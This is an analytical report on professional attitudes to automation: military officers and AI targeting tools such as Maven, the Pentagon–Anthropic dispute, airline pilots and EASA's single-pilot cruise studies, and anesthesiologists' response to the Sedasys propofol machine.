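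International statements have focused on people who trust AI too much. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration that urges states to reduce automation bias by training personnel. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. The cadet experiment is encouraging, though it does not prove that such training works. However, training cannot help much if commanders require people to approve targets faster than they can check them. Kahn and colleagues similarly warn that procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

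### Maven in the war with Iran

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of big data and machine learning, according to the Belfer Center. The Maven Smart System, named after the project, combines data from many sources and helps staff identify targets. Because the system is a decision-support system, the weapons review process in Directive 3000.09 largely does not cover it.

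In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively. Kahn and colleagues, citing a March Bloomberg report, write that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They call such software a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

Commanders still made the final decisions, but far fewer people may have worked on each target before it reached them. In earlier use by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The comparison is rough because the two groups worked in different conditions. Some of the support staff in 2003 would have handled the information by hand and might have noticed a mistake.

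The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a campaign group, argues that people who must approve a thousand targets in a day are "rubber-stamping". One person working a 12-hour shift would have about 43 seconds for each target. That is several times longer than the cadets had to identify an aircraft, but approving a real target involves much more than matching three shapes, because the officer may need to know who else is in the building and how old the information is.

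Kahn and colleagues write that early reports were probably wrong to claim that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to approve each target from an AI system called Lavender. In their view, the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders' choice of threshold mattered more than an individual operator's trust in the system. For the Iran war, data on how many recommendations officers rejected and how long they spent on each would show how much their approval added.

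The cadet experiment may also make human review look more effective than it is in practice, because participants had to choose an answer before they saw the AI's advice. An officer using a targeting system may see its suggestion first and have no independent judgment to compare with it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

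Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

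The Pentagon's refusal does not show that it planned to use Claude in a weapon without human control. It could have wanted to keep people in control and still objected to a company having a say. The dispute was mainly about who sets the limits, and the argument that persuaded the appeals court was about the supplier's power over its product, not the AI's accuracy.

The officers in Lushenko's survey trusted AI more when it was regulated, and American and international regulation raised their trust about equally. They might therefore have welcomed some outside limit on autonomous weapons. The survey did not cover whether a private company should set that limit, and many officers who favor regulation could have sided with the Pentagon on that point.

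### Officers' influence on these decisions

Little evidence suggests that officers' caution determined any of these outcomes. The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 nine months before Lushenko's surveys and more than two years before the cadet experiment, so neither study could have influenced the revision. Officers may have held similar views earlier and expressed them in private. They also have a formal way to raise objections, because the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs is a serving officer and must approve new autonomous weapons. But showing that officers influenced policy would require a case in which they objected and the Pentagon changed its plans.

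With Maven, by contrast, officers' clearest influence was to encourage adoption. The 18th Airborne Corps helped turn the project into a working system, and its results gave other commanders a reason to adopt it. Those officers may have trusted the software because they had tested it, or accepted its faults because it saved so much time and staff. Either explanation would be consistent with Lushenko's finding that support can exceed trust.

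Civilian leaders are now pushing for faster adoption. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. According to the memo, the command's aims are building affordable uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", meaning making an attack or defense cheaper for the United States than for its enemy.

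The project's two leaders report directly to Hegseth. One is a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader, and the other is a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. They wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers instead. Officers will run the command once it exists, and their views could influence how much freedom its drones have. But by then the Pentagon will already have decided to rely on large numbers of cheap drones, and assigning a person to supervise each one would be expensive.

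## Airline pilots and the proposal to fly with one pilot

Some of the officers Lushenko surveyed supported military systems that they did not trust. Most airline pilots, by contrast, like the automation in their aircraft, but their unions are fighting a proposal to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The most likely reasons for their opposition are therefore safety and jobs, rather than a general distrust of machines.

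### What pilots say about automation

By 1995, pilots of the most automated airliners wanted more automation. *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues* (Tenney, Rogers and Pew, 1995) surveyed 132 US pilots of the Airbus A320, Boeing 747-400 and Douglas MD-11 for NASA. The pilots especially wanted help with planning and busy periods. They saw the most promise in systems that share a task with the pilot and were warier of systems that act alone.

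Pilots in other countries do not all share these views. In a survey published in 1997, Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt asked 5,879 pilots in 12 nations about automation and found that attitudes varied about four times as much between nations as between airlines. This suggests that pilots do not share a single professional culture that determines their view of automation.

Pilots do share a culture in other respects. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues describe surveys of more than 15,000 pilots in over 20 countries. Pilots nearly everywhere loved their job, with average ratings of at least 4.5 out of 5 in each of 19 countries. They also tended to believe that fatigue and emergencies did not impair their decisions. The large national differences in pilots' views of automation surprised the researchers.

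Helmreich and colleagues link these differences to power distance, the extent to which people accept unequal authority. Pilots from countries with high power distance liked automation more and used it in more situations, perhaps because they saw the computer as a senior colleague nobody should question. Across the 17 countries ranked on both power distance and liking for automation, the rank correlation is about 0.76.

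But the two rankings agree only because the countries fall into two groups. Ten countries, including Switzerland, Norway and the United States, are at the low end of both rankings, and seven, including Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, are at the high end. Within each group the two rankings are almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 and −0.04. Anything else that separates the groups, such as how long their airlines had flown automated aircraft, could explain the pattern equally well.

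Whatever the cause, a comparison of American pilots with, say, German doctors could mistake a national difference for a professional one.

### Hutchins's challenge to the surveys

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, came to doubt that such surveys mainly record pilots' experience. In 1998 his team repeated 15 questions from a 1989 survey by Earl Wiener (Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*). They sent 2,909 questionnaires to Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline and got 562 usable replies.

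The pilots were fairly positive about automation. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, they gave 3.84 to the statement that they used automation mainly because it helped them get the job done. They also worried about losing their flying skills (3.43) and said the automation still surprised them (3.37). Pilots with and without military training gave similar answers.

These results closely matched Wiener's, although Wiener's pilots worked for another airline and had less than half as much experience with automated aircraft. Hutchins's team then interviewed pilots at a different airline who were about to learn to fly the A320. Those who had flown automated aircraft raised the same concerns as those who had not. A typical concern was that pilots' skills erode because the aircraft does everything and the pilot only monitors it.

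In an undated draft, *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, the team argues that pilots learn such beliefs from one another and use them to answer both surveys and interviews. To test this, they used the interviews to predict whether pilots would mostly agree or split into two camps on each question in the 1998 survey. They were right on nine of the ten questions they scored. Random guessing would do that well about 1 percent of the time.

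The test is weaker than this makes it seem because the team already had the survey data when it made the predictions. It also counted slight splits as successes and did not score an eleventh question, which had an ambiguous result. A fair test would require predictions made before anyone had seen the answers.

The answers may also have stayed stable over the ten years because both surveys covered pilots of the same aircraft, the 757. In the 1998 survey, pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were more comfortable with automation. Pilots who disliked automation may have avoided those aircraft, but this result is hard to explain if surveys record only shared beliefs.

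The interviews are better evidence for Hutchins's view, because trainees' concerns cannot come from experience with an aircraft they have not flown. Survey answers probably mix belief and experience in unknown proportions, as the draft acknowledges, so they are a poor guide to whether a pilot can safely fly alone. The draft recommends watching pilots at work instead.

### Final authority at Airbus and Boeing

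Some of the A320 trainees worried about whether the pilot or the computer had final control. One said, "I don't want a computer interpreting what I do." In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers do interpret the pilot's commands before moving the control surfaces. Airbus and Boeing engineers made different choices about how the aircraft should respond when a pilot commands something dangerous.

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has hard limits on what the pilot can do. In normal operation, its computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g or stalling the aircraft. The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has soft limits that the pilot can override. If the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can overpower it.

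There are good arguments for both hard and soft limits. With Airbus's hard limits, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull all the way back without judging how much the aircraft can take. Boeing's soft limits can be exceeded if the pilot faces an emergency that no designer foresaw. Supporters of soft limits cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985 and survived a recovery of roughly 5 g, twice the Airbus limit, though hard limits might have stopped it from rolling over in the first place.

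Airbus engineers trust pilots less than Boeing engineers do, but only at the edge of safe flight. Airbus also trusts pilots in some of the worst situations, since its computers drop several of the protections when important sensors fail. The two groups of engineers share a profession but wrote different rules, so a common engineering culture can't explain either choice.

Boeing's later conduct also shows that a company doesn't always follow its design philosophy. On the 737 MAX, it installed software that pushed the nose down in response to a single sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manuals. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing's engineers had given the software too much power, partly because they wrongly assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and respond correctly within seconds.

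### The removal of the flight engineer

Large airliners once carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a separate panel. A 1948 US rule required one on aircraft over 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the regulator replaced this weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload on each aircraft, which made it easier to certify jets for two pilots.

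Two unions had already fought over the third seat. Flight engineers, many of them former mechanics, had their own union, while the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted the seat for pilots. After a presidential commission proposed a settlement in 1961, most US airlines eventually filled the seat with people trained as pilots. As a result, the jobs ALPA later defended were held largely by its own junior members.

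By 1980, manufacturers had automated much of the flight engineer's monitoring and moved the remaining controls within the pilots' reach. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) argued that the new airliners still needed three people for safety, and in early 1981 it threatened to halt flights nationwide. The Reagan administration responded by appointing a three-member task force under John McLucas, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). ALPA called off the stoppage and agreed to accept the result. In July the task force concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member.

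Boeing then converted 767s that it had begun building with an engineer's station. Unions elsewhere held out longer, and the Australian airline Ansett took its first 767s with three-person cockpits. Airlines kept flight engineers on most older aircraft until those aircraft were retired, so the job disappeared over decades.

ALPA's warning looks mistaken in hindsight. Airline accident rates fell over the following decades as two-pilot aircraft became standard, though better engines, training and warning systems also contributed. The task force also had good evidence, because airlines had flown the two-pilot DC-9 since 1965.

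This history gives some reason to doubt pilots' unions when they say a smaller crew is dangerous, but the analogy is limited. Without a flight engineer, the two pilots could still check each other, and either could land the aircraft if the other collapsed. A pilot alone in the cockpit would have neither protection.

### The proposal for single-pilot cruise

Manufacturers presented two ideas to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests elsewhere on the aircraft. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), the aircraft carries only one pilot. EASA commissioned a study of both from a group that was led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and included the German Aerospace Center. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the main results.

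Pilots already fly alone for short periods. During "controlled rest", one pilot may sleep in the seat for up to 45 minutes, then must wait another 20 before taking control. Single-pilot cruise would extend the time alone to between 120 and 150 minutes and let the resting pilot leave the cockpit. Pilots could then take turns resting for much of a long flight.

The proposal appeals to airlines because very long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that crew members can take turns. The two arrangements would compare as follows on a hypothetical 12-hour flight with ten hours of cruise.

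| | Three pilots, two always at the controls | Two pilots, one at the controls in cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the controls for each pilot | 8 hours | 7 hours |
| Rest for each pilot | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Time with one pilot at the controls | 0 hours | 10 hours |

In theory, the airline could use two pilots instead of three and everyone would get more rest. But current limits on duty time would stop two pilots from flying many of these routes, so the savings depend on the law. Rutten and colleagues define single-pilot cruise as a way to extend flight time, but their economic analysis assumes that the limits will stay the same, so it finds costs for new systems and training and almost no savings. If regulators relaxed the limits, the result could be very different.

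### Incapacitation

A pilot who is partly impaired may be a bigger problem than one who collapses. The companion study, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (2025), gives a rate of less than one case of full medical incapacitation per million flight hours. In a survey of European pilots for the project, respondents reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which is at least 2,000 times as often.

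At the survey's rate, a flight with ten hours of single-pilot cruise would have about a 2 percent chance of an episode of subtle incapacitation. The figure is rough because the survey did not define the term, and many respondents probably counted ordinary tiredness. It could also be too low, since pilots reported only what they had noticed.

Today, airlines rely on each pilot to notice if the other becomes incapacitated. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with an average of 90 seconds. European researchers used this average as the standard for any system that would replace the second pilot in this role. They found no instrument that could measure every kind of impairment. Eye trackers may fail in bright light or when a pilot wears sunglasses, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their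 bodies.

Airlines could instead have cabin crew visit the cockpit every 15 minutes. If a pilot fell ill at a random moment, the next visit would come after 7.5 minutes on average, five times the human standard. A flight attendant might also miss confused behavior that another pilot would recognize, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

Accident data from the 1980s show how much a second pilot can matter. US investigators recorded 51 pilot incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and other on-demand flights, there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with one pilot. These figures overstate the danger of single-pilot cruise, because a second pilot would still be on board and the autopilots would be far better. They are more relevant to flights with one pilot throughout.

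A pilot left alone can also crash the plane deliberately. In 2015, after the captain of a Germanwings flight stepped out of the cockpit, the co-pilot locked him out and flew into a mountain, killing 150 people. Single-pilot cruise would create the same opportunity for hours at a time, and EASA says that any future cockpit designed for it would need a way to prevent security threats.

### Fatigue and waking up

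In an A320 simulator, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots also reported boredom throughout, and their workload was comfortable or lower, so the routine danger is having too little to do. Fatigue already affects flights with two pilots, and many respondents to the incapacitation survey had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so. More chances to rest might help, but the study could not establish whether pilots would end up less tired.

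Another problem is sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, which can impair the resting pilot's judgment for up to 35 minutes. If a 150-minute break has to include that recovery, less than two hours remain for sleep. In an emergency, the pilot at the controls would have to choose between working alone and accepting help from someone not fully awake.

In a second experiment, in an A350 simulator, most pilots found it hard to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time. Several considered the rule unrealistic, especially if the captain was the one who had been asleep. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, both pilots would need to put on oxygen masks within 15 to 30 seconds, and the researchers doubted that a sleeping pilot could do so in time.

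One result was more favorable to the proposal. Crews dealt with an engine fire about as well after an interrupted single-pilot period as after normal flying. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test the harder case in which the fire wakes the pilot.

The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic suggests how hard it can be to join an emergency late. The captain returned from a break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had less than three minutes before impact and did not work out what was wrong. Two other pilots were at the controls throughout, so the crash also shows that having a second pilot does not guarantee safety.

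Even a healthy, alert pilot needs the toilet after just over two hours on average. If the need is urgent while the other pilot is asleep, there could be nobody at the controls who is fit to fly.

### Lost cross-checking

Airline pilots are trained to check each other's actions and decisions. In the A350 experiment, one pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The pilots found the mistake only when the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. One case cannot show how often such errors would happen, but almost all the participants said they missed having someone to check their work.

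Software can catch some predictable errors, such as a wrong altitude setting. Software that can detect a poor choice of airport, given the weather, the fuel and a passenger's condition, is much harder to build. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checking in all relevant situations. A pilot who reviews a decision alone may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

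The second pilot catches the first pilot's mistakes as well as the computer's. In earlier cases, such as air defense, the operator is supposed to catch the computer's mistakes. Making the autopilot more reliable does little to replace one pilot's check on the other.

### The June 2025 finding

The researchers concluded in June 2025 that nobody could currently show that single-pilot cruise is as safe as flying with two pilots. EASA agreed, adding that the conclusion applied to current cockpit designs and was subject to the limits of the research.

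The finding does not show that single-pilot cruise is dangerous. European regulators require proof of equal safety before they change the rule, so missing evidence counts against the proposal. Some evidence was missing because manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they planned to use to detect incapacitation, brief a returning pilot or support a pilot flying alone. Airbus or another company might have better systems than those the researchers reviewed.

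The objections also differ in how easily engineers could answer them. A company could test an incapacitation detector against the 90-second standard and publish the results. Cross-checking is harder to test, because the test would have to cover rare situations that nobody has thought of. The 1981 task force could consult years of experience with two-pilot jets. The European researchers had no record of large airliners flying routinely with one pilot, and airlines cannot build up that record until regulators allow such flights.

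The companion study sets even stricter requirements for whole flights with one pilot. Near the ground, software would have to notice an incapacitated pilot almost instantly and take over. It would then have to choose an airport, fly there and land. Such an aircraft could practically fly itself, and the pilot would mainly make decisions in unforeseen events. Giving each flight a full-time assistant on the ground would save little, since the airline would still need two people per flight.

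One pilot is already allowed to fly some small business jets, such as the Cessna Citation 525 and the HondaJet. Regulators accept this partly because a crash would kill fewer people. An airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers, so regulators can reasonably require two pilots on airliners even if they trust the automation equally in both kinds of aircraft. The FAA has also become stricter about some small jets. Htin (2026), in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*, reports that on September 29, 2026, the agency ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly several Citation models certified for two.

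### Safety evidence and job interest

Manufacturers say current automation, combined with new equipment, procedures and training, can make single-pilot cruise as safe as cruise with two pilots. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus called the concept "an ambition for long haul flights". Its aims included detecting drowsiness, simplifying the cockpit and reducing the risk of error. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in single-pilot cruise being judged safe, because an aircraft that needs fewer pilots would be easier to sell.

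Airlines have mostly been quieter, although they would gain most from smaller crews. Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on single-pilot cruise for the A350. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, joined the study's consultation group, as did the pilots' unions, Airbus, Dassault and Embraer.

EASA had the project stop updating its website and stay away from public events because the topic was so sensitive, according to Rouwhorst's *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (2025). Professional associations and unions had paid particular attention to the topic. The unions may therefore have affected how openly researchers discussed their work, but there is no sign that they affected the results.

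The unions set out their case in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper by IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA, the international federations of airline pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers. They submitted it in August 2025 to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for civil aviation. The paper cites many of the same hazards as the European study but makes a stronger claim, describing the risks as "beyond tolerable levels". The study had found only that nobody could demonstrate equal safety.

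One way to separate the unions' safety arguments from their interest in jobs is to imagine that airlines guaranteed every pilot's job and pay. A lone pilot could still fall ill or choose the wrong airport, so those objections would remain. The argument that junior pilots learn by flying beside senior ones would partly remain, since the two would spend less time together. The guarantee would greatly weaken the warning in ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* that "automation-driven de-staffing" will spread to the cabin, the ramp and the control tower.

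The timing also suggests that the unions did not wait for the evidence. In October 2024, the ITF's congress resolved to oppose any cut in crew requirements, eight months before the European study's final reports. The resolution also covers future proposals, so it would apply even to a system that passed every test. Some earlier results from the study were already available, and a union may reasonably oppose a risk before researchers have finished measuring it. But a position that no result could change defends the pilots' jurisdiction as well as safety. Critics would say much the same of the anesthesiologists who opposed an automated sedation machine.

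The unions' claims can be true even though the unions have an interest in the outcome. Researchers working under an EU contract tested the main hazards and found that the second pilot does things no available system can replace. That evidence would justify keeping two pilots for now regardless of what the unions say, but it does not support their stronger claim that automation can never make up for the missing pilot.

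### The two-pilot rule in late 2026

The unions submitted their paper to ICAO as an information paper, so they were not asking the assembly for a decision. They argued that changing the two-pilot minimum would take extensive work by ICAO, national governments and airlines. ICAO matters because long-haul flights cross many borders, and permission from Europe alone would be of limited use to an airline flying to a country that still required two pilots at the controls.

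In December 2026, ITF joined the pilots' campaign to keep two pilots on the flight deck of every passenger aircraft. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes this as the first time workers from across aviation have united on the issue. Sara Nelson, who chairs ITF's civil aviation section, called the proposal to fly with one pilot "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". According to ITF, some airlines still support it.

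EASA has shifted its rulemaking toward a "smart cockpit" that would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. Airlines would first use the equipment with two pilots, and EASA would consider smaller crews only if data from those flights showed a safety benefit. The unions also want automation that supports two pilots, so they have little reason to oppose this step. But each flight with the new equipment would help build the operating record that supporters of single-pilot cruise now lack.

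## Anesthesiologists and the automated sedation machine

Regulators have not allowed single-pilot cruise, so nobody knows how many airlines would adopt it. US regulators did approve Sedasys, a machine that gave the sedative propofol to healthy patients during a colonoscopy without an anesthesiologist in the room. Anesthesiologists opposed it, and hardly any hospitals bought it. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, launched it in 2014 and announced its withdrawal in March 2016. Gastroenterologists, who perform colonoscopies, had campaigned for easier access to propofol, but most of them did not buy the machine either, so anesthesiologists' opposition may not fully explain the poor sales.

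### How Sedasys controlled the drug

Before Sedasys, American patients usually had one of two kinds of sedation. A nurse gave midazolam and an opioid such as fentanyl under the gastroenterologist's direction, or an anesthesia professional gave propofol. Propofol starts working within a minute and wears off in four to eight minutes. No drug reverses its effects, and it can quickly take a patient from moderate sedation, in which the patient still responds to voice or touch, to general anesthesia.

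Sedasys measured oxygen saturation, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested whether the patient was responsive, by asking the patient to squeeze a vibrating handset and timing the response. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), the US Food and Drug Administration's file on the machine, describes how it used these measurements:

1. The clinician entered a dose rate. The machine calculated a first dose from the patient's weight and gave it over three minutes.
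2. The clinician could raise the rate, but had to wait three minutes between increases. The machine limited increases if the patient responded poorly. The clinician could also give a small extra dose every 90 seconds.
3. If oxygen saturation fell below 96 percent, the machine supplied more oxygen.
4. At 92 percent, it sounded an alarm and paused the drug, then restarted it at a lower rate once the patient recovered.
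5. If the patient stopped breathing or saturation fell to 85 percent, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

The machine could therefore reduce or stop the drug by itself, which is about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but only a person could increase the dose. After a warning, a clinician could give an extra dose even during an alarm. Sedasys replaced the anesthesiologist, but a person still monitored every step. The gastroenterologist stayed in the room with a team member, typically a nurse, whose only job was to manage the sedation.

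### The pivotal trial

Ethicon's main trial, run at eight US sites in 2007, randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to midazolam and an opioid. Everyone knew which method each patient received. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. Patients had either a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, in which the doctor passes a camera through the mouth.

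| | Sedasys | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 496 | 504 |
| Low oxygen, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Low oxygen, upper endoscopy | 12% | 17% |
| Deeper sedation than intended | 2.4% (12) | 1.0% (5) |
| Average recovery, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Average recovery, upper endoscopy | 3.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction, colonoscopy (0–100) | 92 | 76 |

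The trial's main measure combined how often, how far and for how long oxygen saturation fell below 90 percent. A patient who stayed 5 points below that level for 20 seconds would score 100. Colonoscopy patients averaged 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 without it. Two sites produced about 82 percent of the comparison group's total score, but Sedasys's advantage remained statistically significant when the FDA excluded them. The difference for upper endoscopy could have been due to chance.

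The over-sedation result is less certain. If the two methods were equally risky, a gap as large as 12 to 5 would still appear about one time in ten. None of the 496 Sedasys patients had a serious adverse event, but a sample that size can't rule out a true rate as high as about one in 165.

The trial also changed the drug and the machine together, so it cannot show how much Sedasys added to propofol's own advantages, such as fast recovery. It did not compare Sedasys with an anesthesiologist giving propofol, the service the machine might replace. The FDA asked for data comparing the two after rejecting the machine. Johnson & Johnson replied that the agency had never raised the idea, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC Review.

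### Rejection and approval

In May 2009, an FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 to recommend approval with conditions. Johnson & Johnson told investors in April 2010 that the FDA had rejected the machine anyway (Tsikitas, *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*). FDA officials thought the cases of over-sedation did not justify letting more kinds of clinicians give propofol, and no study had tested whether the company's proposed training would prepare them. The company appealed, and the FDA agreed to reconsider, which it had done only once before (Becker's ASC Review, *FDA Reconsiders Approval of Personalized Sedation System*).

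The FDA approved Sedasys on May 3, 2013, for adults who were healthy or had only mild illness. Clinicians who used it needed special training, and an anesthesia professional had to be on site to help in an emergency. To have the on-site requirement lifted, the company had to pass two more studies. The first would fail if staff missed a single alarm among 866 patients. The second would fail if anesthesia professionals had to rescue two of 7,430 patients. At the trial's rate, about 180 of those 7,430 patients would be sedated too deeply, and to pass, the gastroenterologist's team would have to manage nearly all of them alone.

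### Gastroenterologists and anesthesiologists

Anesthesiologists and gastroenterologists were already disputing who could give propofol before the trial. The drug's label restricts it to people trained in general anesthesia who are not also performing the procedure. The American College of Gastroenterology petitioned the FDA to remove this restriction, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2005) testified against it. The FDA denied the petition in August 2010, a few months after rejecting Sedasys.

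Gastroenterologists wanted control over sedation and faster recovery for patients. Otto Lin, a gastroenterologist at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, said the machine let his team use propofol "without having the added cost of having anesthesiologists" (*Virginia Mason Medical Center gastroenterologists use Sedasys system for propofol delivery*, Becker's ASC Review).

That cost was anesthesiologists' income. Lin's (2017) review of sedation methods reports that the share of endoscopies with propofol sedation rose from 14 percent in 2003 to about half in 2013, and that anesthesia professionals gave most of it. When a Toledo patient asked a family friend, an anesthesiologist, about Sedasys, the friend replied, "That's going to replace me", according to *New machine could one day replace anesthesiologists* (Frankel, 2015). Under the FDA's conditions, anesthesiologists would also have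 to rescue patients whose sedation they had not managed.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) made a serious safety case, arguing that the company had too little safety data, that the machine's oxygen and carbon dioxide measurements had limitations, and that the machine could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness (Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Responds to FDA’s Rejection of Johnson & Johnson’s Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*). The society's standing position is that patients on propofol need the care required for deep sedation even when doctors intend something lighter, because the depth can change quickly and unpredictably (American Society of Anesthesiologists, 2004). The trial partly supports this position, since twelve patients became more deeply sedated than planned. The machine can stop the drug, but it cannot open a blocked airway.

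The best evidence against the ASA's position comes from procedures in which nurses gave propofol without the machine. A worldwide review that Lin cites covered 646,080 of these procedures and found 11 emergency intubations and four deaths. Lin also found no good evidence that propofol given by anesthesiologists is safer than midazolam given by nurses. However, the anesthesiologists in those comparisons may have treated sicker patients, and the nurses' patients were mostly low-risk.

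Not all anesthesiologists opposed the machine. One of them, Randy Hickle, came up with the concept, according to *Sedasys launches computer-assisted personalized sedation system* (Becker's ASC Review). Another, Talmage Egan, who was a paid adviser to the company, wrote in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* that Sedasys offered "intriguing opportunities for collaboration" between specialties. An international society of anesthesia drug experts designed the training course. Interests seem to explain who supported Sedasys at least as well as a shared professional attitude does, although the evidence comes from organizations and individual doctors rather than a survey of both professions.

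### Results at Virginia Mason

Only a few hospitals used Sedasys, and Lin describes Virginia Mason as the only US center to adopt it for routine care on a large scale. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) compared 2,677 colonoscopies done there with Sedasys to 2,286 done the year before with midazolam and fentanyl. Average recovery time fell from 45.6 to 31 minutes, which would free about 650 hours of recovery-room time over the year. Two patients briefly needed help breathing through a mask, and none had a serious complication from sedation.

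Upper endoscopy was riskier than colonoscopy. Six of 926 upper endoscopy patients needed a mask, a rate nearly nine times as high. One member of the FDA panel had proposed excluding upper endoscopy from the approval, but nobody seconded the motion.

These results are encouraging but not independent. Five of the colonoscopy study's authors, including Lin, had been consultants for Sedasys. Because the comparison was with the previous year, other changes at the hospital could also have shortened recovery.

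### Why so few hospitals bought it

Only four hospitals were using Sedasys by May 2015, according to The Washington Post's *‘We are convinced the machine can do better than human anesthesiologists’* (2015). Lin reports that the company sold ten systems or fewer. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a US government summary based largely on press articles, attributes the low uptake to the ASA's opposition and the limits on what the machine could do.

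The ASA probably had the most influence before the launch. It may have contributed to the five-year wait between application and approval and to the rule that an anesthesia professional be on site, although the FDA also had reasons for caution from the trial. After approval, the ASA issued guidance on using such machines (Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Releases Guidance on Sedation Using SEDASYS System*), but it could not stop a hospital from buying one.

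Anesthesiologists Mohamed Mahmoud and Keira Mason blame the product in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (2018). They argue that the machine could not deepen sedation by itself, gave the drug too slowly for short procedures, and left patients and doctors unsatisfied because the FDA allowed only moderate sedation. The three-minute first dose was long for an upper endoscopy, which took about 12 minutes at Virginia Mason. In the trial, clinicians gave at least one extra dose in 77 percent of the colonoscopies, which suggests that the basic dose was often too light.

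Yet doctors in the trial were much happier with Sedasys than with midazolam. Both findings make sense if many potential buyers were comparing Sedasys with the deep sedation they already got from anesthesiologists. In *High Incidence of Burst Suppression during Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Colonoscopy*, 118 of 119 patients reached a depth consistent with general anesthesia. Doctors who were used to such still patients could find moderate sedation a step backward.

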